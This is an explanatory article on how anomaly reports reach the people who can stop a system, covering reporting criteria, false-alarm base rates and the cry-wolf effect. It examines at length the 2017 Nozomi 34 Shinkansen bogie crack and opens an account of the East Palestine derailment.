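# Anomaly reports and human intervention: reporting criteria in rail, aviation and AI agents

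## What an anomaly report is and the decision it serves

An anomaly report is a message from a person or machine telling a supervisor that something is not as it should be. The supervisor is whoever has the authority to stop, inspect or redirect the system: a train dispatcher, an air traffic controller, a pilot, or the user of an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line). In December 2017, the crew of Nozomi 34, a Japanese high-speed express, noticed a burning smell and an unusual noise. The train kept running for about three hours with a cracked undercarriage frame before staff took it out of service.

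Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, divide anomaly handling into detection, interpretation and intervention, and note that human experts still make most of the decisions about intervention. Their scheme has no separate step for reporting, which is a reasonable simplification when the same person monitors the system and intervenes. When the observer and the supervisor are different people, or the observer is a machine, reporting needs its own step between detection and interpretation.

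The chain can break at any of these links. Sometimes nobody notices the deviation, because no sensor or person is in the right place or because it looks normal. Barenji and Khoshgoftar distinguish a single reading far from the norm from two harder cases. In the first, a reading is abnormal only in its context. For example, 70 degrees is normal for a motor under load but not for one that has been idle all night. In the second, a group of readings look normal individually but are abnormal together.

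Someone may also notice an anomaly and tell nobody because they assume it is minor or that a colleague has already reported it. Or the supervisor may receive the report and misunderstand it. The last and least visible break occurs when the supervisor understands the report, but a technician is waiting for the dispatcher to decide while the dispatcher is waiting for the technician to recommend something, and neither has a clear duty to act. What happens then depends on the default action, which is whatever the system does when a report is unclear or unanswered. For example, a moving train keeps going.

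### What a report can contain

Few real reports contain everything a supervisor could use. The table lists eight elements a report can include, illustrated with an invented fault in a ship's cooling pump.

| Element | Example | What the supervisor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outlet pressure is 2.1 bar; normal is 3.0 | Check the reporter's conclusion |
| Place and time | Pump 3, 14:05 | Send someone, or compare other readings |
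| Trend | Down from 2.6 bar at 13:45 | Tell a stable fault from a growing one |
| Likely cause | Worn seal | Choose the right repair |
| Confidence | About one in three | Weigh the fault against the cost of stopping |
| Consequence if true | Engine overheats | Judge how much is at stake |
| Action requested | Switch to pump 4 and inspect | Know what the reporter wants |
| Time left | About 40 minutes to the 1.1 bar minimum | Decide whether there is time to check first |

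Existing standards cover different parts of this list. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a message format for public warnings that sensor systems can also use, has separate fields for urgency (the time available to prepare), severity (the intensity of the impact) and certainty (the confidence in the observation or prediction), along with the area affected and instructions for the recipient. Separate fields are useful because a remote chance of disaster and a near-certain nuisance may both rate "medium" on a single priority scale, though they call for quite different responses.

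American flight rules require less. Under section 91.187 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a pilot flying under instrument flight rules in controlled airspace must report any malfunction of navigation, approach or communication equipment as soon as practical. Pilots must identify the aircraft and the equipment, state how much the fault impairs the flight, and say what help they want, but they don't have to report the trend or the time left.

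A short message can be enough if the supervisor already knows the rest. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for industrial control, takes this approach to alarms in process plants. ISA's *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* defines an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a timely response", and describes how plants document each alarm's consequence and corrective action in advance so that operators can train on them. An ISA technical report adds the setpoint and the cause to that record. A red lamp is a nearly complete report for an operator with this training, but anyone else would also need this documented information.

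An anomaly report is vague when its words fit many different states of the world. It is uncertain when the reporter does not know the true state but describes clearly what is known and what is not. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a children's hospital where most clinical alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor". These texts were vague because the same one could mean a loose sensor or a stopped heart. An engineer who reports that pressure has fallen to 2.1 bar, and that she cannot tell whether the seal or the gauge has failed, is uncertain about the cause, but her supervisor knows to read a second gauge next.

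Supervisors should therefore treat vague and uncertain reports differently. If a report is vague, they should ask the reporter, who may well know more than the message conveys. Further questions achieve little when the reporter is uncertain, so someone has to go and look. Fixed vocabularies reduce vagueness to some extent. *CAP Alert Elements*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide to the OASIS format, defines "Likely" as a probability of 50% or more and "Possible" as under 50%, and it also allows "Unknown".

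### Thresholds, named events and judgement

A reporting criterion is a rule about which observations someone must report, and in what form. It can be based on a measured threshold, a list of named events, or the reporter's own judgement. The flight-training site Boldmethod (2018) lists the reports that American pilots must make to air traffic control, and the list includes criteria of all three kinds.

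Under the threshold rule in that set, a pilot must report when the average true airspeed at cruising altitude differs from the flight plan by 5 percent or 10 knots, whichever is greater. Rules of this form are easy to apply and audit, and a machine can apply them as well as a person can. But they tend to miss problems that stay within the limit. At a filed speed of 400 knots the limit is 20 knots, so a pilot flying 18 knots slow need not report it under this rule, whether the cause is harmless or the start of something worse. Such rules also miss a value that is climbing steadily but is still under the limit, and several readings that are each slightly off. They can't cover smells or anything else that no instrument measures.

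Reporting criteria can be a list of named events, such as loss of navigation capability. Pilots can apply the list without measuring anything, and a new pilot can learn it in an afternoon. Lists tend to miss events that nobody foresaw and events that only partly fit, such as a receiver that still works but drifts. Drafters can anticipate some of these gaps, as in Boldmethod, where the wording covers "complete or partial loss" of the instrument landing system receiver. Lists can also grow without limit as accidents prompt new entries, and a long list is hard to remember in an emergency.

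Section 91.183 of the same regulations, which Touring Machine reproduces, ends with a judgement clause requiring the pilot to report "any other information relating to the safety of flight". In principle this covers whatever the thresholds and lists miss, but it depends on a reporter who recognises what the observation means and is willing to be wrong about it in front of others. It tends to miss embarrassing observations and ambiguous ones, which a busy person can explain away. Two competent people can read the clause differently, and it is hard to show afterwards that either of them broke it. The clause is worth having as a backstop, but if an organisation relies on it alone, what gets reported depends on who is on duty.

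An organisation also needs an escalation threshold, because none of these criteria settles what the supervisor must do with the report. This threshold is a value or condition at which the report must go to a higher authority or lead to a set action. *For the record fix it*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes one example. If an aircraft becomes unairworthy in flight, regulation 91.7(b) requires the pilot in command to discontinue the flight, which means landing at the first available airport consistent with safe operations.

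### When a stop is worth its cost

Where no rule dictates the action, the supervisor has to weigh a stop against the risk of carrying on. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss if it is real and the system carries on, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on costs pL on average and stopping costs C, so a stop is worth its cost when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

The rule assumes that the stop comes in time to prevent the whole loss. If the stop would prevent only half the loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles. This is one reason a report should state how much time is left.

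Consider an invented railway on which 1 run in 1,000 has a serious fault. A detector catches 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the sound runs. Those figures sound good. In 100,000 runs there are 100 faults, of which the detector reports 95 and misses 5. There are also 99,900 sound runs, and 1% of them produce 999 false alarms. The supervisor thus receives 1,094 reports, and the share that are true is

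95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%.

About nine in a hundred reports are true, although the detector is wrong on only about one run in a hundred. Faults are so rare that even a small error rate on sound runs makes false reports outnumber true ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) likewise note in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that an alarm with a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate can still be mostly wrong if failures are rare.

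Suppose a stop costs 20 and a failure costs 10,000. Stopping is justified whenever the probability that the report is true exceeds 20/10,000, or 0.2%. A probability of 8.7% is more than forty times that threshold, so the supervisor should stop the train even though there is probably nothing wrong with it.

| Policy over 100,000 runs | Stops | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
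| Stop on every report | 1,094 | 5 | 71,880 |
| Stop every run | 100,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |

Before any report arrives, the chance of a fault is 0.1%. This is below the 0.2% threshold, so carrying on is the right default when the detector has reported nothing. It may not be the right default when a report has arrived that nobody can understand, because even a garbled report may raise the chance of a fault above 0.2%, which would take only a small increase.

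Verbal scales also work poorly with such a low bar. On the WMO scale, a report with a 9% chance of being true is "Possible" at best, the same word used for a 49% chance. A supervisor whose bar is 0.2% needs to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10 from 1 in 10,000, and a scale with its numerical boundary at 50% helps little with that.

### Why supervisors come to discount reports

The best policy in the table produces 999 needless stops and 95 useful ones. If the line has 100 runs a day, the supervisor halts about one train a day and finds a real fault every ten or eleven days. Any ten consecutive reports have about a 40% chance of all being false. There is little room to make the detector stricter, because removing 900 of the false alarms would save 18,000, and missing two more faults would cost more than that.

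Working systems can have similar shares of false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in American en-route air traffic control, 62% of conflict alerts (which warn a controller that two aircraft are getting too close) and 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false.

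People respond less to alarms that are often false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The clearest evidence for it comes from experiments by Manzey and colleagues. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which they had to respond to quality alarms while doing a separate arithmetic task. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the alarms were true, let them practise with feedback, and then told them the actual figure. The students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of trials, the 10% group responded to only about 16% of alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students in the 10, 30 and 50% groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

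The students had good reason to ignore a mostly false alarm. The experiment gave two points for a correct response and took away two for either kind of error, so responding was the better choice only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. The result shows that people adjust to the share of true reports, but the experiment did not test whether they adjust as far when a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. If they did, a supervisor on the invented railway would stop for only 16% of reports and, with no way to pick out the true ones, would let about 80 of the 95 detected faults continue.

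In a hospital, where a missed alarm can be fatal, Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had recently produced many alarms that required no action. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and classified 5,070 alarms. Among the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward required no action. When an intensive-care patient had produced fewer than 30 such alarms in the previous two hours, the modelled response time to a potentially critical alarm was 2.8 minutes. It was 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79 alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. This observational study was too small to adjust for workload, and a patient whose monitor sounds constantly may simply have a busier nurse. Response times also varied by alarm type in a later study by the same group, summarised in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with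 pediatric monitor alarms*. They were 1.2 minutes for lethal arrhythmia alarms and 10.4 minutes for the rest.

There is also good evidence that frequent false alerts do not always make people respond more slowly or less often. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. About 47% of the alerts were false, yet controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. A plausible explanation is that they watch the same aircraft on their own screens and do not depend on the alerts to follow the traffic.

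The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports that reading. It gave 80 new participants a way to check each alarm against reliable data, which took them away from the arithmetic task for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, participants checked most of them, nobody ignored nearly all of them, and 98% of decisions on alarms were correct. Participants got less arithmetic done as a result, completing about 61 orders compared with about 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, the check took almost twice as long, but only 3 of the 60 participants ignored most alarms. In a fourth, the benefit of checking depended on how much other work people had to do.

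On the invented railway, a check that cost 2 and showed for certain whether a train had a fault would cut the cost of handling the 1,094 reports from 21,880 to 4,088, because only the 95 trains with real faults would have to stop. The saving depends on a report specific enough to show the supervisor what to check and early enough to leave time for it.

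## A Japanese express that ran on for three hours: Nozomi 34, 2017

Nozomi 34 was a 16-car Shinkansen express from Hakata, in the south-west, to Tokyo. West Japan Railway (JR West) operated it as far as Shin-Osaka, where a crew from Central Japan Railway (JR Central) took over. On 11 December 2017 it left Hakata on time at 13:33, and a cabin attendant noticed an odd noise before the first stop. Dispatchers knew of a burning smell within the hour. From 15:31 the technicians on board wanted to inspect the train and the dispatchers were prepared to stop it if necessary, but nobody got under it to look until 17:03, at Nagoya.

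The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2019) traces the noise and the smell to a fatigue crack in the front bogie of car 13, the fourth car from the head of the train. A bogie is the wheeled frame that carries one end of a car. By Nagoya the crack ran 146 mm up a steel beam 170 mm high. The frame had bent and pushed an axle out of position, so the coupling between the motor and the gears was turning about 24 mm off centre, although its design allowed only about 10 mm. The coupling heated to around 300°C, and its grease leaked and smoked. The air conditioning took in air from under the floor and drew the fumes into car 13 and the cars behind it. About 1,000 passengers were on board, and no one was injured.

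The manufacturer had ground the bottom plate of the beam down to 4.7 mm at its thinnest point, below the 7 mm minimum. A work instruction forbade the grinding, but the workers who assembled the beam had not received it. JR West's periodic inspections did not include a crack test at that weld, because no bogie had cracked there before. A daily inspection on 10 December and a check during the turnaround at Hakata also found nothing, so the first warnings came from people on board.

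### Noise, smell and haze before Okayama

The cabin attendant heard a high-pitched whistle in the vestibule at the Tokyo end of car 13. He heard it again on his way back through the train and told the conductor. By the time the conductor arrived, the train was slowing for Kokura and the sound had dropped. The conductor thought it was much the same as usual.

After the train left Kokura at about 13:50, a purser (one of the on-board sales staff) smelled burning in car 8 and heard a "ting" in the same vestibule of car 13. Another purser smelled burning in the catering rooms of cars 7 and 8. The conductor went to check, noticed a faint smell in car 7, and radioed JR West's operation dispatcher, who managed trains and crews. He reported a smoky smell in cars 7 and 8 and no unusual sound. Two colleagues had heard an unusual sound by then, but he had listened for it himself and found nothing wrong.

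On his supervisor's advice, the dispatcher arranged at about 14:30 for three maintenance technicians to board at Okayama. The smell had drifted back through the train, so he had no reason to connect it with car 13. The reported location led the technicians to wait on the platform beside cars 8 and 9, four or five cars away from car 13, and they noticed nothing as the train came in. At Nagoya, about 100 minutes later, technicians waiting for car 13 heard it rattle as it arrived. The damage had grown by then, so the Okayama team might have heard little even beside car 13.

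The symptoms also came and went. After Hiroshima, at 14:35, the smell had gone, and the conductor told the dispatcher. After Fukuyama, at 14:59, the noise in car 13 was louder, and a passenger reported smoke there. Staff who checked found the cabin hazy, with an oily burnt smell and a slight vibration.

Just before the train reached Okayama at 15:15, the conductor called again and spoke to a different dispatcher, who handled passenger services. The conductor said that something like smoke had appeared in car 13. The dispatcher did not treat this as an emergency, because the conductor sounded calm and had not said it was definitely smoke. He also thought the conductor would have mentioned a fire if there had been one. But JR West's rules required crews to stay calm in an emergency, so a calm voice was weak evidence that there wasn't one. The dispatcher was right that there was no fire, but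 he could have checked by asking what the conductor could see and whether it was getting worse. A colleague then reported the problem to the operation dispatcher as a smell in car 13.

### The calls at 15:31, 15:38 and 15:55

About ten minutes out of Okayama, the technicians reached car 13 and heard a loud whine, like something rotating. One of them felt a vibration through the floor near the washroom. The technician who spoke first to the dispatcher was 60 and had more than 24 years' experience, while the one who made the later calls had five months' experience. The dispatchers had about four years' experience each, and most people in their post had previously been drivers or conductors.

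At 15:31 the conductor radioed the operation dispatcher, mentioned the smell and a cloudiness in the cabin, and handed over to the senior technician. The technician said that the smell was slight but the noise was severe. He said that he personally would like to inspect the underfloor, but asked whether there was no time for it. He told investigators that he had meant something like "is it difficult to stop between stations?", though his memory of the words was unclear. The dispatcher, whose duties centred on keeping trains running normally, did not hear the technician's remark as a request. The technician had stated his wish and the main objection to it in the same sentence.

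The dispatcher replied, "Is there any hindrance in the train operation?" The technician answered that he did not think it had gone that far, but that he could not tell what was happening because he had not seen under the floor. The dispatcher concluded that there was no hindrance and did not take into account the technician's reason for doubt. The technician's report was clear but uncertain, so more questions could not help, yet the dispatchers asked the same question in four different forms over the next 24 minutes.

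Still in the 15:31 call, the dispatcher rephrased the question, asking whether the technician didn't feel that there was a hindrance. The technician said that the noise grew when the driver applied more power, so it might come from the motor equipment. He then made the clearest proposal of the afternoon, giving an action, a place and a reason. JR West's chronology, *乗務員、車両保守担当社員、指令員に関する事柄*, records it, in rough translation, as "to be on the safe side, shall we do the underfloor at Shin-Osaka?" The dispatcher did not hear the proposal.

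At that moment a second dispatcher had asked the first how things stood, and the first had taken the receiver from his ear to answer. The second dispatcher asked because he meant to stop the train, between stations if necessary, if there was any hindrance. When the first dispatcher came back on the line, he asked the technician to wait a moment. The least experienced technician, listening on the train, took this to mean the dispatcher was arranging the inspection.

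The supervising dispatcher had also been following the call. He walked over and told the others to stop the train and inspect it if anything was abnormal. A severe noise from under the floor would seem to meet that low threshold. But he was told that there was a noise, no smell and no hindrance, which addressed whether the train could run rather than whether anything was abnormal. Neither he nor the second dispatcher felt able to conclude that it couldn't run.

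The senior technician then suggested cutting out the motors of car 13 as the next best thing, because he doubted that an underfloor inspection would be possible. The dispatcher understood this as a replacement for the inspection. At about 15:38 the least experienced technician reported a high-pitched noise and a slight vibration. The second dispatcher asked whether it was all right to assume there was no problem with running the train. The technician said they could not judge because they had not checked the underfloor. A minute later the dispatchers told the driver to cut out the motors.

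This was a reasonable test, since a noise from the motors under power should have changed. At Shin-Kobe, at 15:48, two of the technicians got off and shone torches into the gap between the car and the platform, but saw nothing wrong. When the train moved again, the noise had not changed. That made the motors a less likely cause, which left the running gear, but the dispatchers just had the driver restore the motors and carried on.

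At about 15:55 the technician reported that the noise had not changed and seemed to come from around the bogie. The first dispatcher reminded him that they had asked many times, and wanted him to confirm that his impression was that there was no hindrance. The technician would not, saying that he could not judge from on board or say for certain that nothing was wrong, and that he was sure the train was not in its usual state. The dispatcher still believed there was no hindrance because of the senior technician's answer at 15:31, even though a test had since failed and a second technician had declined to vouch for the train.

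The dispatcher thought that the technicians, as the experts on the vehicle, would say plainly if it was dangerous and would ask outright for an inspection if they needed one. The technicians thought that the decision to inspect was the dispatcher's and that he was already arranging it. Each side therefore took the other's silence as reassurance. The technician with five months' experience did not notice that no answer had come. He was busy preparing to get off at Shin-Osaka, and he also thought that JR West staff could not inspect a train there, because the station belonged to JR Central.

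The board calls this interdependence and lists it among the main reasons the train kept going. It is less sure about the effect of the dispatchers' wording. The Japanese original, the Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道重大インシデント調査報告書* (2019), defines four grades of certainty. The lowest covers findings that are merely possible and is translated in the English version as "somewhat likely". The board thinks questions worded as if the train would continue probably made the technicians hesitate to give a more serious report. It rates it only "somewhat likely" that those questions steered the conversation away from stopping. It gives the same grade to its psychological explanations, which are a tendency to treat abnormal events as normal and a tendency to favour information that supports one's hopes. These grades are sensible because the findings rest largely on what staff remembered afterwards.

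### From Shin-Osaka to Nagoya

The train reached Shin-Osaka at about 16:01 and left two minutes later with a JR Central crew. The outgoing driver told his successor about a burning smell in cars 7, 8 and 13 and said technicians had checked but could not find the cause. The conductors heard that there had been a smell in car 13, that technicians had inspected it, and that the train was still running because the smell did not seem to affect its operation. They also heard that the technicians had reported to the dispatcher and that no instruction had followed, which was the closest anyone came to telling the new crew that the matter was unresolved.

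The only mention of the noise was on a written card for the driver, which gave it as the reason for cutting out the motors. JR West's summary of the handover does not mention the haze or the vibration.

The two companies' dispatchers worked in the same place, and those from JR Central had already overheard the order about the motors. When they asked about it at about 15:38, a JR West dispatcher told them that the smell had faded and that the technicians reported no hindrance. Around the same time, a technician was telling him that they could not judge.

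As the train pulled out of Shin-Osaka, two of the technicians on the platform heard a scraping sound from car 13, and one reported it. The JR West dispatcher understood him to describe a "tickity-tick" and thought it did not sound urgent. The JR Central dispatcher understood that the technicians had heard a creak when they got off, and took it for the ordinary creaking of a train standing at a platform.

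| What people noticed or said | Who received the message | What the recipient understood |
|---|---|---|
| Whistle and "ting" in car 13, burning smell in cars 7 and 8 | JR West operation dispatcher | Smoky smell in cars 7 and 8, no unusual sound |
| Haze, oily burning smell, louder noise and vibration in car 13 | Passenger-service dispatcher | Something smoky in car 13 |
| Something smoky in car 13 | JR West operation dispatcher | A smell in car 13 |
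| Severe noise; probably not serious, but impossible to tell without looking | Supervising dispatcher | A noise, no smell, no hindrance |
| Impossible to judge without looking | JR Central dispatcher | The technicians report no hindrance |
| Scraping as the train pulled out | JR Central dispatcher | A creak while the train stood still |

Most of the information lost as the reports were passed along concerned trend and doubt: the noise had grown since Hakata, and the people who heard it could not say what it was. The reports still included most of the symptoms' names and the phrase "no hindrance", which was the least well-founded statement in the chain and the easiest to repeat.

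JR Central's dispatchers had received a reassuring account, but they still asked a conductor to check cars 8 to 14 for smells and to watch car 13 at Kyoto. At about 16:12, one dispatcher asked the Nagoya depot whether technicians could board. He did this for any report of a noise in a cabin, regardless of how worried he was. The depot decided there was too little time for a check on board and sent technicians to wait on the platform instead.

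After Kyoto, at about 16:18, the conductor noticed a smell like a burnt candle and a noise like wind, and reported both. A purser noticed the noise, the smell and a white haze. She told nobody, because she could see two conductors talking and assumed they were discussing it. At about 16:25 the dispatcher asked the driver whether his monitor showed anything abnormal. It didn't, and the dispatcher decided the train could go on as far as Nagoya.

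The train arrived there at 16:53. Two technicians on the platform heard a rattle from car 13, went in and smelled burning. They called an engineer at the depot, who asked the dispatcher to hold the train because it needed an underfloor inspection. The doors had already closed for departure, but the dispatcher called out to his colleagues, and one of them told the driver not to move. The engineer had asked for a specific action and given the reason, and the dispatcher acted without first asking whether there was a hindrance.

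The technicians went under the car at about 17:03. They found oil around the gear box and a wheel that was hotter than its neighbour, and at about 17:10 they told the dispatcher that the train could not continue. They still did not know about the crack. It was found at about 23:40, more than six hours after the train went out of service, while staff were trying to move the car to the depot. A JR West employee had noticed a line on the bogie frame in a photograph and asked JR Central to look.

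### Rules for noises and none for a burning smell

JR West had written rules for unusual noises, and one of them, read literally, required the crew to stop the train. A driver who detected an abnormal sound had to stop at once, and a conductor had to pull the emergency brake switch or sound the emergency buzzer. They then had to report to the dispatcher, and the underfloor had to be inspected. A note to the rule defined an abnormal sound as one outside normal experience that the crew considered dangerous or unusual. The same procedure applied when the cause was unclear.

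JR West told the board that the rule did not apply, because the crew had not understood the situation as dangerous. But the definition covers situations that are "dangerous or not usual", which is much broader than "dangerous" alone, although the English text is a rough translation and the Japanese prevails. By 15:55 a technician had told the dispatcher outright that the train was not in its usual state. JR West may have had a practical reason for the narrower reading. Its dispatch office logged 101 reports of abnormal noise between 1 April and 11 December 2017, or one every two and a half days. Crews who stopped for each of them would have halted an express several times a fortnight, mostly for things like creaking doors.

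The dispatchers worked from a flow chart that listed three noises, described with the imitative words Japanese speakers use freely for sounds: "Go-Go-Go", "Ka-Kon-Ka-Kon", and "Goh" accompanied by vibration. If a conductor confirmed a noise in the cabin and it matched one of these, the dispatcher was to stop the train and have staff inspect beneath the floor. If it matched none of them, the crew would patrol the cabins more often and technicians would come aboard.

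The chart also listed the faults that the three noises might indicate, including damage to the coupling between the motor and the gears. That coupling was failing on Nozomi 34, and the board thinks it highly probable that the noise came from there. But people on the train heard a "hoot", a "ting" and a whine, which didn't match the sound the chart gave for that fault, and JR West concluded that the noise was not one for which the chart required a stop.

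Imitative words let a dispatcher hundreds of kilometres away ask about a specific sound. But they work only if a given fault always makes the same noise and different people choose the same word for it, and neither was true on Nozomi 34. The sound changed with speed and grew over the afternoon. After Okayama, one purser heard a "thump-thump" from under the floor of car 13, arguably the closest match to the chart's list that day, but there is no sign that a dispatcher was told. Over two telephone calls, the description of the sound at Shin-Osaka changed from scraping to a "tickity-tick" and then to a creak.

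JR West had no rule for a burning smell. Its procedures for nasty smells covered evacuating passengers from poisonous gas, which the crew ruled out because no passenger felt ill. The procedure for fires applied when staff found smoke, but the crew decided that the haze was not smoke because they could find no source and it soon cleared. They checked each symptom against the manual separately, and none met its criteria. A loud noise, a burning smell, a haze and a vibration in the same car are much more alarming together than any one of them alone, but the manual had no entry for the combination.

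The dispatchers' manual did contain a general instruction. It described acting on speculation as the most dangerous thing a dispatcher could do and required the safest action whenever the situation was unclear, so the written default was to stop. But the board notes that once staff had decided no specific entry fitted, their choice depended heavily on past experience. The noises they had dealt with before had turned out not to matter.

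Dispatchers from the different companies could also bring more people into the decision by holding a formal joint consultation. JR West's dispatchers took part in 361 of these between April and 11 December 2017, 48 of them about vehicles. Consultations were held when a delay or cancellation had occurred or seemed likely, so in effect the threshold for escalation was lateness. Nozomi 34 did not meet it, because the damaged train ran on schedule all the way to Nagoya. The first consultation about it began at 17:12, after it had stopped for good.

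### How often a noise led to an inspection

One of JR West's 101 noise reports led a crew to stop the train for an inspection. No dispatcher ordered a stop because of a noise. Technicians boarded to inspect in 4 cases, or 4.0%. Over the same months, JR Central received 156 reports of noise on its line, and technicians boarded in 127 cases, or 81.4%. The Japan Transport Safety Board infers that JR West was used to leaving inspections until the end of the journey, but it warns that a simple comparison may be improper because circumstances differed between cases.

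The gap is too wide to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Both companies inspected the trains eventually, JR West at terminal stations or depots and JR Central after they had reached the depot. They differed in how often a technician went to listen during the journey. JR West did send technicians aboard Nozomi 34, so its low rate alone cannot explain the failure. As the technicians kept saying, a check from inside the cabin could not establish whether the bogie was sound. It could only show whether somebody needed to look underneath, and JR West's dispatchers had little recent practice in acting on such a result.

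Noise reports were also the wrong comparison for Nozomi 34. In those eight months, neither company had a case of a burning smell or smoke that came from a vehicle fault. Two earlier incidents on JR West's line resembled Nozomi 34. In March 2010 a passenger on Nozomi 56 reported a car full of smoke, a burning smell and a loud sound. After the train stopped at Shin-Kobe, staff found a broken gear box and leaking oil. In January 2017 the conductor of Nozomi 31 saw a spark and heard clanging from under the floor, and the driver made an emergency stop. The conductor looked underneath, found nothing wrong, and the train went on. At Hakata, technicians found damage to the gears and the coupling.

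Two incidents are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that a burning smell or metallic clanging from under the train deserves much more attention than a creaking door. The board argues that staff could have used such cases in judging Nozomi 34. A technician who cannot say whether a 300 km/h train is safe has hardly shown that the danger is below the invented railway's 0.2% threshold. The Nozomi 31 incident also shows that an inspection can miss a fault, particularly when the inspector is not a vehicle technician.

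### Warnings in the train's own data

Car 13 had been carrying evidence of the crack since the day before. Each Shinkansen car rests on four air springs, two on each bogie, and the train measured their pressure in order to adjust acceleration and braking to the weight of the passengers. A recorder kept the readings for the previous 12 days. After the incident the board used them to calculate what it calls the diagonal inner pressure difference. For a crack at the front left, this is

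D = (front right + rear left) − (front left + rear right).

If more passengers sit on one side of the car, or at one end, both brackets rise by about the same amount and D hardly changes. If a crack weakens the frame, the spring above the crack and the one diagonally opposite lose some of their load to the other two, so D rises and stays up.

In car 12, which had no fault, the ten-minute average of D moved briefly when passengers got on and off or when the track twisted, and otherwise stayed near zero. In car 13, it tended to be positive throughout the day before the incident and grew on that day's last run. On 11 December it rose quickly on the outward journey to Hakata, when nobody reported a noise or a smell, and then faster still on Nozomi 34. Signs of trouble therefore appeared in the pressures before anyone on the train reported a problem.

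No system was calculating D at the time, and the board says only that such monitoring might have caught the damage early. The board's comparison used one healthy car on one train. To set an alarm level, an operator would need to know how far D drifts in thousands of healthy cars. On the outward journey, trackside detectors had also recorded higher temperatures than usual at the bogie, but these were below the alarm value.

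The driver's display showed nothing abnormal. The board lists this as one reason JR West's dispatchers had no clear sign of danger, and JR Central's dispatcher relied on it at 16:25. The display was good evidence about faults that the train could detect by itself, but a cracked frame was not one of them. Both companies only later began to fit an alarm that uses the air-spring pressures.

### A new question and a new default

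On 27 December 2017 JR West published its own findings, and the transport ministry told railway operators across Japan to respond to abnormal smells or sounds with prompt inspections and to give priority to the judgement of staff on the spot. JR West set out its measures on 30 March 2018. Under one of them, dispatchers would ask "Will you inspect the vehicle?" instead of "Is there any hindrance in the train operation?"

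*のぞみ 34 号重大インシデント*, Ikeda's student paper on engineering ethics from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, recommends much the same thing. Ikeda argues that asking whether an inspection is necessary leaves two clear choices and makes an inspection easier to propose. The new question would also have been easier for the technicians on Nozomi 34 to answer. They could not answer the old one without seeing under the floor, but they could have answered the new one at 15:31, since the senior technician had just said that he wanted to look.

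JR West also made a rule for combinations of noise, smell, haze and vibration, and trained all its train crews and dispatchers in it. Crews smelled the vehicles' oils and greases to learn to recognise them. People with maintenance experience joined the dispatchers from January 2018, and the office got extra loudspeakers for the radio so that more than one person could hear a conversation. New inspection teams started at Okayama in February 2018 and at Hiroshima that December. Dispatchers were also to offer a joint consultation when they handed over a train with a vehicle fault, even if the train was on time.

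The most important change was to make stopping the default when staff could not confirm that a train was safe. JR West repeatedly told them not to hesitate to stop in such cases. In 2019 the board likewise recommended that staff treat a situation they cannot identify as one that could lead to a serious accident, and that companies revise their manuals so that the train stops first and staff check it afterwards. Staff no longer have to establish that there is a hindrance before the train stops, so "I cannot judge because I have not seen underneath" is now a sufficient reason to stop it.

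It is less clear who makes the final decision. The ministry and JR West gave priority to on-the-spot judgement, while the board wanted everyone to understand that the dispatcher has the authority to continue or suspend a journey. These positions can be reconciled if doubt on the train is enough to stop it and only the dispatcher can let it continue. Without a rule like this, technicians and dispatchers could easily end up waiting for each other again.

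On 14 June 2018, less than three months after JR West announced the changes, Nozomi 176 struck a person between Hakata and Kokura. The driver heard a strange noise in a tunnel. According to Bayle's *Human body part found on cracked ‘bonnet’ of Japanese bullet train*, which relays an account from the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun*, he assumed from past experience that he had hit an animal, thought so small an incident posed no risk to passengers, and did not report it.

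Staff discovered damage to the nose of the train at Kokura at about 14:10, but the train continued its journey. grapee's *Remains of human body found in cracked bonnet of Japanese bullet train*, which draws on the *Sankei* newspaper, reports that the train made an emergency stop at the next station, Shin-Shimonoseki, where an inspection revealed human remains. None of the approximately 200 passengers was hurt. JR West said that staff should have stopped and inspected the train as soon as they discovered the damage, and promised to instruct them properly.

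These second-hand accounts of a single case cannot show whether stops and inspections became more common after March 2018. They do show a gap that better questions from dispatchers could not close, because the driver had explained the noise to himself before any call took place. His explanation was plausible, since trains do hit animals, and a rule about situations that staff cannot identify does not affect someone who believes he has identified the situation. The damage at Kokura should have prompted a reassessment, because it was visible and did not depend on how anyone interpreted a noise.

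## A hot wheel bearing below the alarm limit: East Palestine, 2023

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car overheated and failed. Thirty-eight of the 149 cars left the track. Three tank cars of flammable or combustible liquids broke open, a fire spread through the wreck, and about 2,000 people had to leave their homes. Nobody died, though the railroad later reported 24 minor injuries from inhaling fumes.

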